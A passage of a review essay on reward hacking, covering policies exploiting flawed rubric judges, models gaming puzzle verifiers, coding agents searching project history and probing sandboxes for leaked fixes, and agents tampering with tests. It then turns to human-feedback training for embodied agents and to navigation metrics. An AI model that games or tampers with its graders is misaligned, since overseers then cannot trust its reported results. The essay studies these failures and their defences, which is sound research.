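The reinforcement learning experiments are more convincing. Çağatan and Zhao trained four smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the visible reward. Before training, all four did badly on both the visible reward and the hidden score, and the gap between the two appeared only later. After training on Boat Race, the two larger models went back and forth on one tile. This earned them about as much visible reward as Qwen3-235B-Thinking had earned by completing laps, but almost nothing on the hidden score.

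The researchers tried giving credit for individual steps instead of whole episodes, asking the model to explore, letting it see more of its own history, and adding randomness to its choices. None of these worked. Asking it to explore only delayed the same result, and more randomness either changed nothing or made the model's output incoherent. Çağatan and Zhao attribute these failures to the models' competence. A language model can read the grid and head straight for the nearest reward from the first episode, so it may never try the alternatives that a less capable agent would find by chance.

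All of these changes were to the agent, but the fault was in the reward. The same training worked well, including at the larger sizes, in a puzzle that tested whether the agent could cope with moved obstacles and whose visible reward matched what the designers wanted. The gridworld results therefore support the 2018 view that designers should respond to gaming by improving the detector.

### When the detector is a language model

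Developers often use a language model as the detector for tasks that no simple program can check. In *Gaia2*, Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026) describe a benchmark of 1,120 tasks for an assistant in a simulated smartphone, such as updating contacts or ordering a cab if nobody replies in time. They encountered what they call "judge-hacking", in which an agent's output overwhelmed the judging model into accepting it.

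The judge was a poor detector even without an exploit. On 450 runs that people had labelled, a language model working alone reached a precision of 0.53, so nearly half of the runs it accepted were failures. Froger and colleagues raised precision to 0.99 by using a program to compare each action that changes something, such as sending a message, with a list of required actions that a person wrote in advance. The program checks exact details, order and timing, and the language model judges only flexible parts, such as the wording of a message.

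Many tasks, such as giving health advice, have no list of required actions. For these, a judging model often scores answers against a rubric, which is a written set of criteria. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Wang, Hao and colleagues gave such a judge a known flaw and watched what a policy did with it. The reward was

R = J + 0.5b

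where J is the ordinary judge's score, and b is 1 if the answer has some irrelevant feature and 0 if not. The feature was a set of favoured words, a particular layout, a phrase of blessing, or praise for the answer itself. They tested each one on general instruction-following and on health questions, with a policy of 4 billion parameters.

The policy exploited the flaw in six of the eight cases. As in the Atari experiment, the total reward kept rising while the ordinary judge's score levelled off or fell. On a separate test of instruction-following, training without the flaw raised the model's score from 31.7 to 33.3, while training with the bonus for self-praise lowered it to 23.7. The harm was smaller on health questions, where the model that had learned to use the favoured words scored 44.4. This was above its starting score of 42.8 but below the 47.4 it could have reached.

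In the instruction-following runs, the policy began to exploit the favoured words after 116 training steps, but began to exploit self-praise only after 478. Wang and colleagues found a likely reason in the early answers. The favoured words were slightly more common in good answers than in bad ones, while self-praise was more common in bad ones. Training the policy to give good answers therefore also encouraged it to use the favoured words.

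The researchers planted these flaws and attached a large bonus to them, so the experiment can't show how often agents exploit flaws that judges already have. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) studied existing flaws in models that grade mathematics. Some of these graders accept meaningless answers, such as a single punctuation mark, even though they have the correct answer for comparison.

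Lyu and colleagues predicted that a policy would first exploit the flaw with the greatest exposure, defined as

exposure = p × f

where p is how often the policy already gives that kind of answer and f is how often the judge accepts it. Their training used 256 answers at each step. A meaningless answer that the policy gives 2% of the time and the judge accepts 60% of the time would therefore earn about 3.1 undeserved rewards per step (256 × 0.02 × 0.6). One that the policy gives 1% of the time and the judge accepts 90% of the time would earn only 2.3, so the policy should exploit the first one sooner, although the second is the worse flaw in the judge.

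The policy exploited the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs. Exposure identified the first flaw in all 12, while the judge's error rate alone identified it in 6. In four further runs, the researchers blocked one flaw with a rule, and the policy found another.

However, this happened only after Lyu and colleagues trained the policy on a set of its own correct answers, about a quarter of which they had replaced with meaningless ones. In six separate runs, a share of 3% to 3.8% was enough. The original policy gave one of the 14 kinds of meaningless answer 19 times in about 175,000 attempts, and without help it exploited nothing in 300 steps. The experiment is better evidence of which flaw a policy will exploit than of how often exploitation happens unaided.

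Their comparison of two related judges shows why researchers shouldn't evaluate detectors only by their accuracy on a fixed set of answers. On hard problems, the policy exploited the judge with 97.9% accuracy on ordinary answers in all three runs, but exploited the judge with 93.3% accuracy in only one. The more accurate judge was more likely to accept the particular nonsense that the policy produced.

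The policy also exploited the judges only on hard problems, which follows partly from the training method. It gives each answer credit relative to eight answers to the same problem. If the judge accepts a share q of the eight, each accepted answer gets a credit of

√(7(1 − q) / 8q)

which is about 2.5 when the judge accepts one answer and 0.5 when it accepts six. On a hard problem, the meaningless answer may be the only one that the judge accepts, and training then reinforces it strongly.

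### When the detector is a program

Success detectors that are programs can be just as easy to exploit. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models puzzles that asked for a general rule separating eastbound trains from westbound ones, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". The verifier only checked that the rule sorted the given trains correctly, so a model could pass by listing the eastbound ones. To catch this, the researchers renamed all the trains and tested the same answer again, because a general rule still works after the renaming and a list of names doesn't.

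Models from the GPT-5 and Olmo 3 families, which were trained by reinforcement learning with automatic verifiers, sometimes submitted lists, and a few disguised the list as a rule. GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Ministral never submitted lists. The models gave 40 such answers in the easier half of the puzzles and 458 in the harder half. GPT-5-mini gave none at its low reasoning setting, 32 at medium and 84 at high.

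These models differ in many ways besides their training, so Helff and colleagues trained two copies of the same model, one with the original verifier and one with the verifier that renames the trains. The first copy increasingly learned to submit lists, and the second did not. This is the clearest confirmation of the 2018 claim that a better detector can stop gaming. The researchers could build the better verifier because they could state exactly what separates a rule from a list. They tested only this kind of puzzle, and for most tasks nobody has such an exact criterion.

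Software tasks raise a different problem, because the correct solution may already exist. Developers often build these tasks by restoring a public project to its state before a bug was fixed, and they sometimes leave traces of the fix behind. An agent that finds the fix will pass the tests without working out how to fix the bug.

Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, gave nine coding models 20 difficult tasks from three large projects, including the Linux kernel, and removed the later fixes. The agents could read files but not change them, and had no internet access. Nearly all of the models still looked for the answer. They searched the project's history for later changes, then the parts of its storage that developers rarely open, and finally the rest of the computer. At least one model did this on 18 of the 20 tasks, and more models tended to do it on harder tasks. The exception was Claude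 Opus 4.8, which was flagged only for inspecting installed packages, an ordinary part of the work on that task. Gui did not test any GPT models.

In one run, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reasoned that benchmarks are often copies of real projects and that the fix might still be there. In another, GLM-5.3 Flash tried to download the published fix, failed, and then worked out its own solution.

How much of this is cheating is debatable. Some of the flagged actions, such as listing the installed libraries, could be part of honest work, and a programmer who found an official fix for a bug would normally be glad to use it. Searching for hidden tests or probing the limits of the sandbox is harder to excuse. Gui believes the models learned to search for answers in training environments that leaked them. That would fit the other experiments, but Gui didn't train any models to test it.

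### Keeping the agent away from its detector

The early agents could not reach the program that gave their reward, but a language model agent may share a workspace with the tests used to grade it. Leike and colleagues considered this situation contrived, but it is now an ordinary possibility. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) audited 1,860 command-line tasks and found that agents told to cheat could do so on 409 of them.

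They also developed a way to repair the verifiers automatically. First they move the verifier to a separate sandbox and pass it only the files the task was supposed to produce. A fairly weak model, GPT-5.6 Luna, then reads the verifier's code and tries to earn full marks without doing the task. When it succeeds, the same model in another role proposes a repair. The repair has to pass a review, and the repaired verifier has to accept earlier honest solutions and allow a fresh attempt at the task to succeed. Then the attacks start again, for up to 15 rounds.

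Zeng and colleagues tested the results with stronger models that they had told to cheat. These figures are for Claude Opus 5, which attempted each of 102 tasks three times.

| Verifiers | Honest attempts that passed | Successful attacks, no help | Successful attacks, given known exploits | Successful attacks, given the verifier's code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1% | 69.9% | 95.4% | 99.3% |
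| Moved to a separate sandbox | 94.4% | 30.1% | 18.3% | 96.1% |
| After all repairs | 91.2% | 12.1% | 5.2% | 63.1% |

Most of the improvement against known exploits came from the separate sandbox, which suggests that many of these exploits were forms of tampering. When Zeng and colleagues made all the repairs without the sandbox, attacks with known exploits still succeeded 82.0% of the time. Leike and colleagues were therefore right that tampering would depend on software design. They had left open whether it would become a problem in practice, and developers have since built many environments in which the agent can interfere with its tests. But Zeng and colleagues' attackers were told to cheat, so the figures measure how easily agents can tamper, not how often they do it unasked.

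Separating the agent from the verifier has a limit when the agent's work is itself a program. The verifier has to run the program to test it, and the running program may be able to change the verifier. In one task, the attacker disabled a tool that the tests used to compare results. After a repair, it found a way to disable the replacement. In such cases, the agent tampers with the detector by submitting an answer, so the two kinds of reward hacking become hard to distinguish.

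That task also shows why repeated repairs are useful. Zeng and colleagues compared their method with a single repair based on up to 15 attacks collected in advance, using the same safeguards for honest solutions. When Opus 5 could read the verifier's code, its attack success rate was 83.3% after the single repair and 63.1% after repeated repairs. The single repair left the vulnerable tool in place because nobody attacked the repaired version.

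This supports the advice to keep updating the detector, though most of the gain came in the first two rounds, when the attack success rate fell from 96.1% to 76.8%. It fell by a further 13.7 points over the next thirteen rounds. The safeguards were also essential. Without them, the attack success rate fell slightly further, to 57.5%, but only 71.2% of honest attempts passed. AGILE's detector had failed in a similar way when it learned to reject correct results.

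The method was less effective on other tasks. On 155 tasks from SETA, the collection that includes the broken Java program, repairs reduced Opus 5's success with the verifier's code from 98.9% to 74.2%. They also lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's honest success rate by eight percentage points. Zeng and colleagues have not yet trained an agent with the repaired verifiers, so it is not yet known whether the repairs prevent reward hacking from developing during training.

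### Catching it afterwards

Developers can also have another model check a record of the agent's actions for reward hacking. In *RH-Detect*, Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) tested six language models on about 5,000 examples. The best, Qwen 3.5 Flash, gave a random example of hacking a higher suspicion score than a random honest one about 96% of the time.

The four strongest models recognised tampering with 98% to almost 100% accuracy, but gaming of an evaluation with only 79% to 92%. So tampering, the kind of reward hacking that most damages a detector, may also be the easiest to recognise afterwards, perhaps because there are few innocent reasons to change a grading program.

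These models were worse at judging long records of an agent using tools, which matter most here. Their accuracy was 11 to 16 percentage points lower on the two collections of such records, and they missed many more cases of hacking. Those collections differ from the others in several ways, so length and tool use may not be the only reasons.

Qwen 3.5 Flash also wrongly flagged 3.5% of honest examples. At that rate, if one run in a hundred involved hacking and the model caught every case, more than three quarters of its warnings would be false. A developer could use these warnings to choose which runs to inspect, but would be unwise to punish an agent automatically for each one.

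### Is evaluating still easier than doing?

Leike and colleagues assumed that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing it. This assumption is hard to test with the best detectors in these experiments, because they had help from people who had already done the task, which makes checking much easier. The phone assistant's verifier worked from a list of correct actions written by a person, and the software tests often came from a bug that someone had already fixed. The judges of mathematics were given the right answer and still accepted nonsense.

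Training an agent also requires that fooling the evaluator be harder than doing the task, which is a stronger condition than the assumption. The round trip through a network that Leike and colleagues used as their example meets this condition because the check covers everything that matters. A test suite checks only a sample of what matters, so an agent may be able to pass it without doing the task. With the original verifiers and their code available, Opus 5 cheated successfully in 99.3% of attempts and solved the tasks honestly in 93.1%, so cheating was slightly easier. After the repairs, honest work succeeded in 91.2% of attempts and cheating in 63.1%.

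A weaker model made those repairs, which is encouraging for the assumption because it means an evaluator need not be as capable as the agent it evaluates. Less encouragingly, the train puzzles, mathematics problems and software tasks all produced more exploitation as they got harder. An agent that can easily do what the user wants has little to gain from a loophole, but users most need evaluation to be easier than doing the work themselves when tasks are hard.

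## Human judgments as a training signal for agents that act

The most direct alternative to an automatic success detector is to have people watch the agent and judge what it does. Between 2020 and 2022, DeepMind's Interactive Agents Team worked towards training agents this way to handle everyday requests, such as setting a cup down near someone. Nobody could write a program to check every such request, or even to decide what counts as "near". The team first trained agents without any human judgments.

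### Why imitation came first

*Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020) introduced the Playroom, a simulated room of toys and furniture with a new layout in every episode. Pairs of people controlled robots in it. One player, the setter, received a general prompt, such as to ask the other player to lift something, and made up an instruction that suited the room. The other, the solver, tried to carry it out. The researchers recorded 610,608 of these episodes, with about 320,000 different messages from setters.

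One episode shows how hard it would be to write a success detector for the Playroom. The setter looked at a red toy aeroplane and typed "please lift the object next to the magenta table". The solver went to the table and lifted a blue keyboard beside it. The team counted this as a success, although the setter had probably meant the aeroplane.

People can judge such cases, but the team argued that these judgments would be almost useless for training an agent from scratch. If an untrained agent succeeds once in a thousand attempts, a judge has to watch about a thousand attempts to see one success, and every other verdict is a failure. The team therefore wanted the agent to copy people first, because human judgments would become useful only once it succeeded often enough for the verdicts to vary.

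The 2020 agent combined behavioural cloning with a learned reward similar to AGILE's. A reward model learned to tell recordings of people from recordings of the agent, and the agent earned reward when its behaviour looked human. An agent trained on this reward without cloning learned nothing in a simple test that involved putting a named object on a bed. Adding the reward to cloning helped, which fits the argument that an agent needs some competence before rewards can improve it.

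The team dropped this reward the following year, in *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* (Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues, 2021). With help from Felix Hill, who had worked on both AGILE and the room with the pencil, they built a larger environment with several rooms, the Playhouse, and recorded almost three years of play there in five-minute episodes. The new agent learned by cloning, and also learned to tell whether an image and an instruction came from the same episode. People who gave it instructions live judged it successful over 70% of the time, 75% as often as human solvers, and it was now good enough to learn from human judgments.

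### Marking moments instead of comparing episodes

Researchers usually collected human judgments by showing people two results and asking which was better, as in the Atari experiment and in the training of chat models. This works well when both results respond to the same request. In the Playhouse, one episode might involve building a tower of tissue rolls and another answering a question about the colour of a chest, so a preference between them would mean little. Starting both episodes from the same situation would help, but this is difficult outside a simulator, and long interactions soon diverge anyway.

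*Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) instead asked people to compare moments within the same episode. Raters moved back and forth through a recording and marked the points where the solver made progress or went wrong. If the instruction was to put an orange duck on the bedroom shelf, the guidelines called for positive marks when the solver picked up the duck, entered the bedroom and placed the duck on the shelf. Picking up something else, wandering into another room or knocking objects over called for a negative mark. Raters could therefore object to how the solver did the task, whereas AGILE's detector received only the resulting state.

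Raters made an average of 14 marks per five-minute episode. The team collected 5,104,000 marks on 364,690 episodes, most of which had a single rater.

### Turning marks into rewards

The reward model takes everything that has happened in the episode up to time t, including images and dialogue, and produces a number U(t), the estimated utility, which represents how well the episode is going. A mark has a direction but no size, so it can't show the model what U(t) should be, only whether it should have risen or fallen. Training takes pairs of moments from the same episode, t₁ and a later t₂, and reduces a loss that depends on the marks between them:

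- only positive marks: −log σ(U(t₂) − U(t₁))
- only negative marks: −log σ(U(t₁) − U(t₂))
- no marks: C × (U(t₂) − U(t₁))²

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into a probability, and C is a constant. The first loss is small if utility rises, the second if it falls, and the third if it stays level. The team ignored pairs of moments with both kinds of mark between them. The method adapts the 1952 Bradley-Terry model, which infers ratings from choices between pairs. In this version, σ(U(t₂) − U(t₁)) is the estimated probability that a rater would prefer the later moment.

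The policy's reward at each step is the change in utility:

r(t) = U(t + 1) − U(t)

Suppose the agent receives the instruction about the orange duck but first picks up a toy car. The utilities in this example are invented.

| Moment | Rater's mark | Utility | Reward since the previous moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent receives the instruction | None | 0.0 | – |
| It picks up a toy car | Negative | −0.7 | −0.7 |
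| It puts the car down and picks up the duck | Positive | 0.6 | +1.3 |
| It enters the bedroom | Positive | 1.1 | +0.5 |
| It puts the duck on the shelf | Positive | 2.0 | +0.9 |

For the first two moments, the loss is −log σ(0.7), or about 0.40. If the model had wrongly raised the utility by 0.7 when the agent picked up the car, the loss would have been about 1.10, and training would have pushed the estimate down. The first and last moments do not form a usable pair because marks of both kinds occur between them.

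The rewards add up to 2.0, the final utility minus the initial utility, if we ignore the usual discount on later rewards. This gives some protection against reward hacking, which the Boat Race puzzle lacked. An agent that kept picking up the duck and dropping it would lose utility with each drop and so gain nothing overall, provided the reward model scored the drops as setbacks.

A reward model trained on the marks alone could also learn to reward tidy movements without taking much account of the instruction, because picking things up and placing them carefully is often progress. The team also trained it on artificial failures made from about a third of the episodes. In some, they replaced the instruction with one from another episode, so the agent might carry the duck neatly to the shelf when the instruction was to lift a boat. Since the images are unchanged, the model can recognise the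 failure only from the words. In other episodes, they replaced something the agent had said with an unrelated remark.

### What the agent learned from the marks

The team started with a cloned agent and trained it further with both cloning and reinforcement learning on the learned rewards. In live sessions, people judged the resulting agent successful 89% of the time, which was about 93% of the rate for human solvers. This was significantly better than the agent trained by cloning alone. The new agent also worked faster, and it outperformed a cloned agent with more than twice as many parameters. The improvement was larger for physical tasks than for answering questions.

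As in the failed Atari experiment, the team trained the reward model first and then used it to train a policy. This time, human evaluations improved along with the learned reward. One likely reason is that the policy started out competent and kept imitating people, so it had less chance to drift into behaviour that no rater had judged. The team noted that such a reward model is useful only for judging behaviour close to the current policy's.

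They also tried updating the reward model, as Leike and colleagues had recommended, but only for the task of building towers. They collected 55,000 episodes with the cloned agent, had raters mark them, and trained a reward model and a new agent. Then they repeated the process with another 66,000 episodes from the new agent. Performance improved both times, and the second agent outscored human players.

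One weakness of the method is that people find it easier to judge immediate progress than long-term consequences. An agent may learn to avoid any step that raters often mark as a mistake, even when it is the only way to reach the goal. For instance, it might avoid taking other toys off a full shelf to make room for the duck.

### Scripted tests and human verdicts

The team also had six scripted tests, in which a program gave a standard instruction or question and checked the result. Three covered going to, lifting and positioning objects, and three covered questions about colour, number and whether something was in the room. Abramson and colleagues had found in 2021 that these programs could be wrong about simple things. An agent might call an object "cyan" or "sky blue" when the program would accept only "blue". A lifting test needs a minimum height, but the right height for a toy may be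 wrong for a table. Correcting the counting test changed its scores by up to 30%. The team warned that such flaws would make agents less natural and less robust if the programs also provided the reward.

*Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* (2022) measured how well faster tests predicted human verdicts. It ranked many variants of an agent by how often people judged them successful in live sessions, then compared this ranking with three others using rank correlation. A correlation of 1 means two methods put the agents in the same order, and 0 means the orders are unrelated.

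| Method | Rank correlation with live human judgment |
|---|---|
| How well the agent predicts recorded human actions | 0.46 |
| Scripted tests | 0.64 |
| People rating how the agent continues a recorded episode | 0.81 |

For the last method, the team replayed a real episode up to a chosen moment, usually around when the setter gave an instruction, and then let the agent take over. People watched the recording and marked it as a success or failure. This took less than a sixth of the human time that live sessions needed.

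The scripted tests were therefore useful but limited, and the team found them least informative about the better agents. The gap between test scores and human ratings was starker in a training experiment from the 2022 work on human feedback. The team trained one agent on the exact rewards from the six scripted tests. It did well on those tests, but people rated it poorly when they watched recordings of it in 162 scenarios from real interactions. The scenarios were difficult because they came from sessions in which people had tried to challenge the agent, but the agent trained on human marks did much better on them.

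This result could mean that the scripted rewards defined success incorrectly, or that they covered too few kinds of request. The team favoured the second explanation. An agent that has practised only six tasks is likely to struggle when someone asks it to put the chairs in a row. Testing which explanation was right would have required scripted rewards for everything people asked for, which nobody could write. The distinction matters for language model agents because they now train on thousands of different tasks, which should help with narrow coverage but does nothing to correct a wrong definition of success.

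### An instructor who cannot answer

Reinforcement learning requires far more practice than people can supervise live, so the team used recordings of setters. They recreated the room from an earlier episode and let the agent act freely while they replayed everything the setter had done and typed.

Suppose the setter types "Put the ball in the box" and the agent asks whether to use the white ball or the red one. The raters' guidelines used this exchange as an example and called for a positive mark because the question is relevant. The 2021 agent could ask such questions because it had learned from people who asked them, but its main training method, reinforcement learning, gave it no chance to use the answers. The setter's side was a recording of what the person did the first time, which might be silence or a new instruction. The agent could therefore learn that a question earns reward from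 the reward model, but not that the answer would help it choose the right ball. The tests based on recorded episodes had the same limitation, because the setter did nothing after the agent took over.

The team tried replacing the recording with a second agent that had learned to imitate human setters, an early form of simulated user. Solvers trained with this agent did as well as the others in live sessions and on easier recorded scenarios, but worse on harder ones. A useful simulated setter needs to give instructions that make sense, are possible in the room and are varied enough to prepare the solver for real people.

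### Later game agents

By 2024, developers had a standard way to train chat models, first by imitation and then with human feedback. Jelley, Cao and colleagues (2024) argued in *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models* that researchers should train game agents the same way. An agent that imitates many players also copies the bad ones, much as a language model trained on internet text can produce unhelpful or toxic replies.

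They tested the idea in *Bleeding Edge*, an online combat game in which each player starts on an island and leaves it by one of three launch pads. They wanted an agent that always chose a particular pad. After imitating almost 10,000 hours of human play, the agent reached one of the pads 56% of the time. Further training on 300 good examples raised this to 89%, with the successful attempts spread fairly evenly over the three pads. They then trained a reward model on comparisons between pairs of attempts and used it in reinforcement learning to train the agent to go reliably to the left pad.

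After the same amount of training, the agent reached the right pad only about 40% of the time. Jelley and colleagues found that only 1% of the earlier attempts that reached the right pad had begun at the starting points on the right. From those points, the agent almost never did anything that the reward could reinforce. They solved the problem by first training the agent to imitate the 20% of attempts that the reward model scored highest. The Interactive Agents Team had described the same difficulty in 2020, but here it affected half of the starting points instead of the whole task.

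The experiment supports the recipe, but it is weak evidence about human judgment because all the preferences came from a program that knew which pad the agent had reached. The agent also received no instruction, since the choice of pad was built into its training. Comparing whole attempts made sense here, unlike in the Playhouse, because every attempt had the same goal.

Google DeepMind stopped using human judgments as the reward for its later game agents. *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds* (Abi Raad, Ahuja and colleagues, 2024) introduced SIMA, which follows short instructions in commercial video games and research environments, including the Playhouse. SIMA learned by behavioural cloning, with a side task of predicting when it would complete the goal, and had no reinforcement learning reward. People still judged many of the results, because the games don't detect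 whether a request such as "make a pile of rocks to mark this spot" has been completed. The judges had at least 16 hours of experience with the game and had to mark an attempt as failed if the agent did something irrelevant first.

Its successor, SIMA 2 (SIMA Team, 2025), is built on the language model Gemini. After imitation learning, it trains by reinforcement learning on tasks that each consist of a saved game, an instruction and a program that checks the outcome. The program provides the reward, though people suggested most of the tasks.

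The SIMA Team tried a different method for games the agent had never played. One Gemini model set tasks, and another used a rubric to score a video of each attempt from 0 to 100, with 50 or more counting as success. The team adjusted the rubric until the scores agreed with people's preferences on a small set of attempts. In the Viking survival game *ASKA*, average scores rose above 50 and sometimes exceeded those of human players. But these scores came from the same kind of Gemini judge that guided the training, and the Atari experiment showed that a rising score from the system used in training isn't enough to show that people would see an improvement.

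### Feedback on steps without human marks

Training for language model agents has moved in the same direction. *From Outcomes to Steps* (Liu, Kai and colleagues, 2026) summarises the change as a move from human preferences to outcomes that a program can verify. The Java task is a typical example. For tasks that no program can check, a judging model often replaces the human rater, as in SIMA 2.

A verdict at the end of a long task gives little indication of which steps helped. Liu and colleagues trained agents on simulated household tasks, online shopping and tool use, and examined the predictions of future reward that a common training method uses to credit individual actions. For decisions far from the end of a task, these predictions ranked alternative actions little better than chance. Their remedy is to train a model to estimate p(t), the probability that the agent will eventually complete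 the task, and to base part of each step's credit on

p(t + 1) − p(t)

An action that raises the estimated chance of success from 0.3 to 0.5 gets a credit of 0.2. Later changes in the estimate also count towards the action's credit, and the whole signal has less weight when the estimates have been inaccurate. The method's success rates were up to 4.1 percentage points higher than those of the other training methods tested.

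The formula has the same form as the Playhouse reward, but p comes from final outcomes, while U came from human marks. If the agent knocks something over on the way to the shelf, a human rater could mark that as a mistake even if the duck ended up in the right place. A model of eventual success would penalise the accident only if it made the agent less likely to pass the final check. But the newer method can reward the agent for clearing a full shelf, which a rater might mistake for a step backwards.

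| Agent | Source of reward | What people contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Playhouse agent, 2022 | Reward model trained on marked moments | Demonstrations, and judgments of the agent's behaviour |
| SIMA | None | Demonstrations, and judgments for evaluation |
| SIMA 2, main training | Programs that check outcomes | Demonstrations and most of the tasks |
| SIMA 2, new games | Gemini, using a rubric | Preferences used to adjust the rubric |
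| Liu and colleagues | Final outcome, with credit for steps that make success more likely | The definition of success |

Language models also make it easier to replace the recorded setter. A model playing the user can answer the agent's questions, which a recording cannot do. But its answers will reflect the model's assumptions about what the user wants, so an agent that does well with simulated users still needs testing with real ones, as the difficult Playhouse scenarios showed.

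### Has the gap returned?

Automatic checks may now agree well with people. *SIMA 2* roughly doubled the success rate of the first SIMA on both human-judged and automatically judged tasks. The SIMA Team had also made its automatic checks stricter. For some tasks, a message had to remain on the screen for several seconds before it counted as success, so that an agent could not pass by accident. But the human-judged and automatically judged tasks were different, so the similar gains don't show how often a program and a person would agree about the same attempt. The verifier of the phone-assistant benchmark Gaia2 provides more direct evidence, since people agreed with nearly all of its acceptances, but it used a human-written list of correct actions.

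Software is a harder case because a change can pass every test and still not be what the project's maintainers want. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) compares code changes proposed by people and by AI agents in five projects. Nearly all the agents' changes came from the coding agent Devin. Maintainers merged, or accepted into the project, 80% of the human changes but only 41% of the agents'.

Much of this difference reflects who is allowed to merge. In one project, people merged 136 of their own changes without anyone else's approval. A fairer comparison is the share of changes approved by someone other than the author, which was 53% for people and 35% for agents. Changes with that approval were almost always merged, whether a person or an agent had written them.

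These figures show that reviewers are less satisfied with the agents' work, but not that tests had overrated it, since some of the rejected changes may also have failed tests. The reasons for rejection suggest more strongly that tests miss problems reviewers care about. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) found that when reviewers rejected an agent's change because of its design, the agent had often given no explanation for the design. Agents also had trouble following a project's conventions. Ordinary tests rarely check for either problem, so rewarding agents for passing them does little to correct it. Measuring how often tests and maintainers disagree requires judgments from both on the same changes, including those that fail the tests but that a maintainer would have accepted.

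## Reaching the goal without following the instruction

A success detector that checks only the final result, as AGILE's did, gives no information about how the agent got there. In 2019, navigation researchers found the same problem in their field's main benchmark, so they measured instruction fidelity, which is how closely the agent's actions match those the instruction described, whether or not the agent reached the goal.

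### Directions through photographed houses

*Vision-and-Language Navigation* (Anderson, Wu and colleagues, 2017) introduced the Room-to-Room benchmark, which uses panoramic photographs taken about 2.25 metres apart in 90 real buildings. The agent stands where one of the photographs was taken, looks around, and either moves to a neighbouring point or stops. One instruction is to go upstairs, past a piano, through an archway and right at the end of a hallway, then wait by some moose antlers.

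The researchers picked pairs of start and goal points, usually in different rooms, and had a program find the shortest path between them. This produced 7,189 paths averaging 10 metres. Paid workers viewed each path on a screen and wrote directions for a "smart robot", with three sets per path. An agent succeeds if it stops within 3 metres of the goal, regardless of what it does on the way.

That scoring matched the workers' guidelines, under which it was "not necessary to follow exactly the path indicated, merely to reach the goal". If an agent had found another way to the moose antlers, the person who wrote the directions would presumably have been satisfied.

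*Stay on the Path* (Jain, Magalhaes and colleagues, 2019) argued that the benchmark was a poor test of language because every described route was also the shortest one. An agent that headed efficiently for the goal would appear to be following the directions even if it ignored most of them. The paper pointed to a suspicious result from other researchers, whose agents scored better after training on extra machine-written directions, even though the middle parts of those directions often had little to do with the path.

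They also argued that the route itself can matter. For example, directions may lead a rescue robot around an unstable part of a building, and taking the direct path instead could destroy the robot.

### Two measures of fidelity

Researchers already had a measure that took some account of the path, success weighted by path length (SPL). It multiplies success (1 or 0) by the shortest possible distance to the goal, divided by the distance the agent walked. This penalises wandering, but it also penalises an agent for taking a long route that the instruction described.

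Jain and colleagues proposed Coverage weighted by Length Score, or CLS, which compares the agent's path P with the described route R:

CLS = PC × LS

PC = average of exp(−d(r, P) / D) over all points r on the described route

LS = E / (E + |E − L|), where E = PC × length of R

Here d(r, P) is the walking distance from a point on the route to the nearest point the agent visited, D is the distance that counts as close enough (3 metres), and L is the distance the agent walked. The first factor, path coverage, is 1 if the agent visited every point on the route, and it falls gradually as the agent strays. The second factor compares the length of the agent's path with the length expected from that coverage. An agent that covered half of the route should have walked about half the route's length, and it scores lower if it walked much more or much less.

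CLS does not account for the order in which an agent visits the places on a route. *General Evaluation for Instruction Conditioned Navigation using Dynamic Time Warping* (Ilharco, Jain et al., 2019) illustrates this with a robot that has to pick up the newspaper at the front door, leave it in the bedroom and come back. A robot that visits the bedroom before the front door can get a perfect CLS because it has covered the whole route, even though it has not delivered the newspaper.

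Their alternative borrows a method from speech recognition, where it matches two recordings of a word spoken at different speeds. Dynamic time warping pairs up the points of two paths in order. The two starts must be paired, and so must the two ends. A point may have several partners, but the pairing may never go backwards. The result, DTW, is the smallest total distance that any such pairing can achieve. A program finds it by filling in a table, where each cell is

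C(i, j) = d(rᵢ, qⱼ) + the smallest of C(i−1, j), C(i, j−1) and C(i−1, j−1)

and rᵢ and qⱼ are the points on the described route and the agent's path. The last cell is the DTW. The normalised version turns it into a score between 0 and 1:

nDTW = exp(−DTW / (n × D))

where n is the number of points on the described route. If the three places in the newspaper example are each 3 metres apart, the robot that visits them in the wrong order has a CLS of 1 but an nDTW of only 0.61.

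### A shortcut, with numbers

In a hypothetical house built around a courtyard, eight points numbered 0 to 7 form a ring, each 3 metres from the next. The agent starts at point 0, and the instruction describes an 18-metre walk through the kitchen and dining room, past points 1 to 5, to a piano at point 6. The agent instead takes the 6-metre route in the other direction, past point 7.

It stops at the piano, so it succeeds, and since it took the shortest path, its SPL is also 1. Its CLS is based on the distance from each of the seven points on the described route to the nearest point the agent visited. These distances are 0, 3, 6, 9, 6, 3 and 0 metres. After the exponential they become 1, 0.37, 0.14, 0.05, 0.14, 0.37 and 1, which average 0.44. The expected path length for that coverage is 0.44 × 18, or about 7.9 metres. The agent walked 6 metres, so its length score is 7.9 / (7.9 + 1.9), or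 0.81, and its CLS is 0.44 × 0.81, or 0.35.

For nDTW, the cheapest pairing has a total distance of 30 metres, so the score is exp(−30 / 21), or 0.24.

| What the agent does | Success | SPL | CLS | nDTW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the described route to the piano | 1 | 0.33 | 1 | 1 |
| Takes the shortcut to the piano | 1 | 1 | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| Takes the described route but stops at point 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.68 | 0.65 |

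SPL scores the shortcut three times as high as the route the user described. The last row shows the opposite problem, with an agent that never reaches the piano scoring higher on fidelity than one that does. For this reason, Ilharco and colleagues recommended multiplying nDTW by success when researchers want a single number. The three agents would then score 1, 0.24 and 0.

### Rewarding the route

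These measures could not show much on Room-to-Room, because its described routes are also the shortest paths. Jain and colleagues therefore made a new data set, Room-for-Room, by joining pairs of paths, along with their directions, when one path ended near the start of another. The new routes are about 20 metres long, while the direct distance from start to goal is still about 10 metres.

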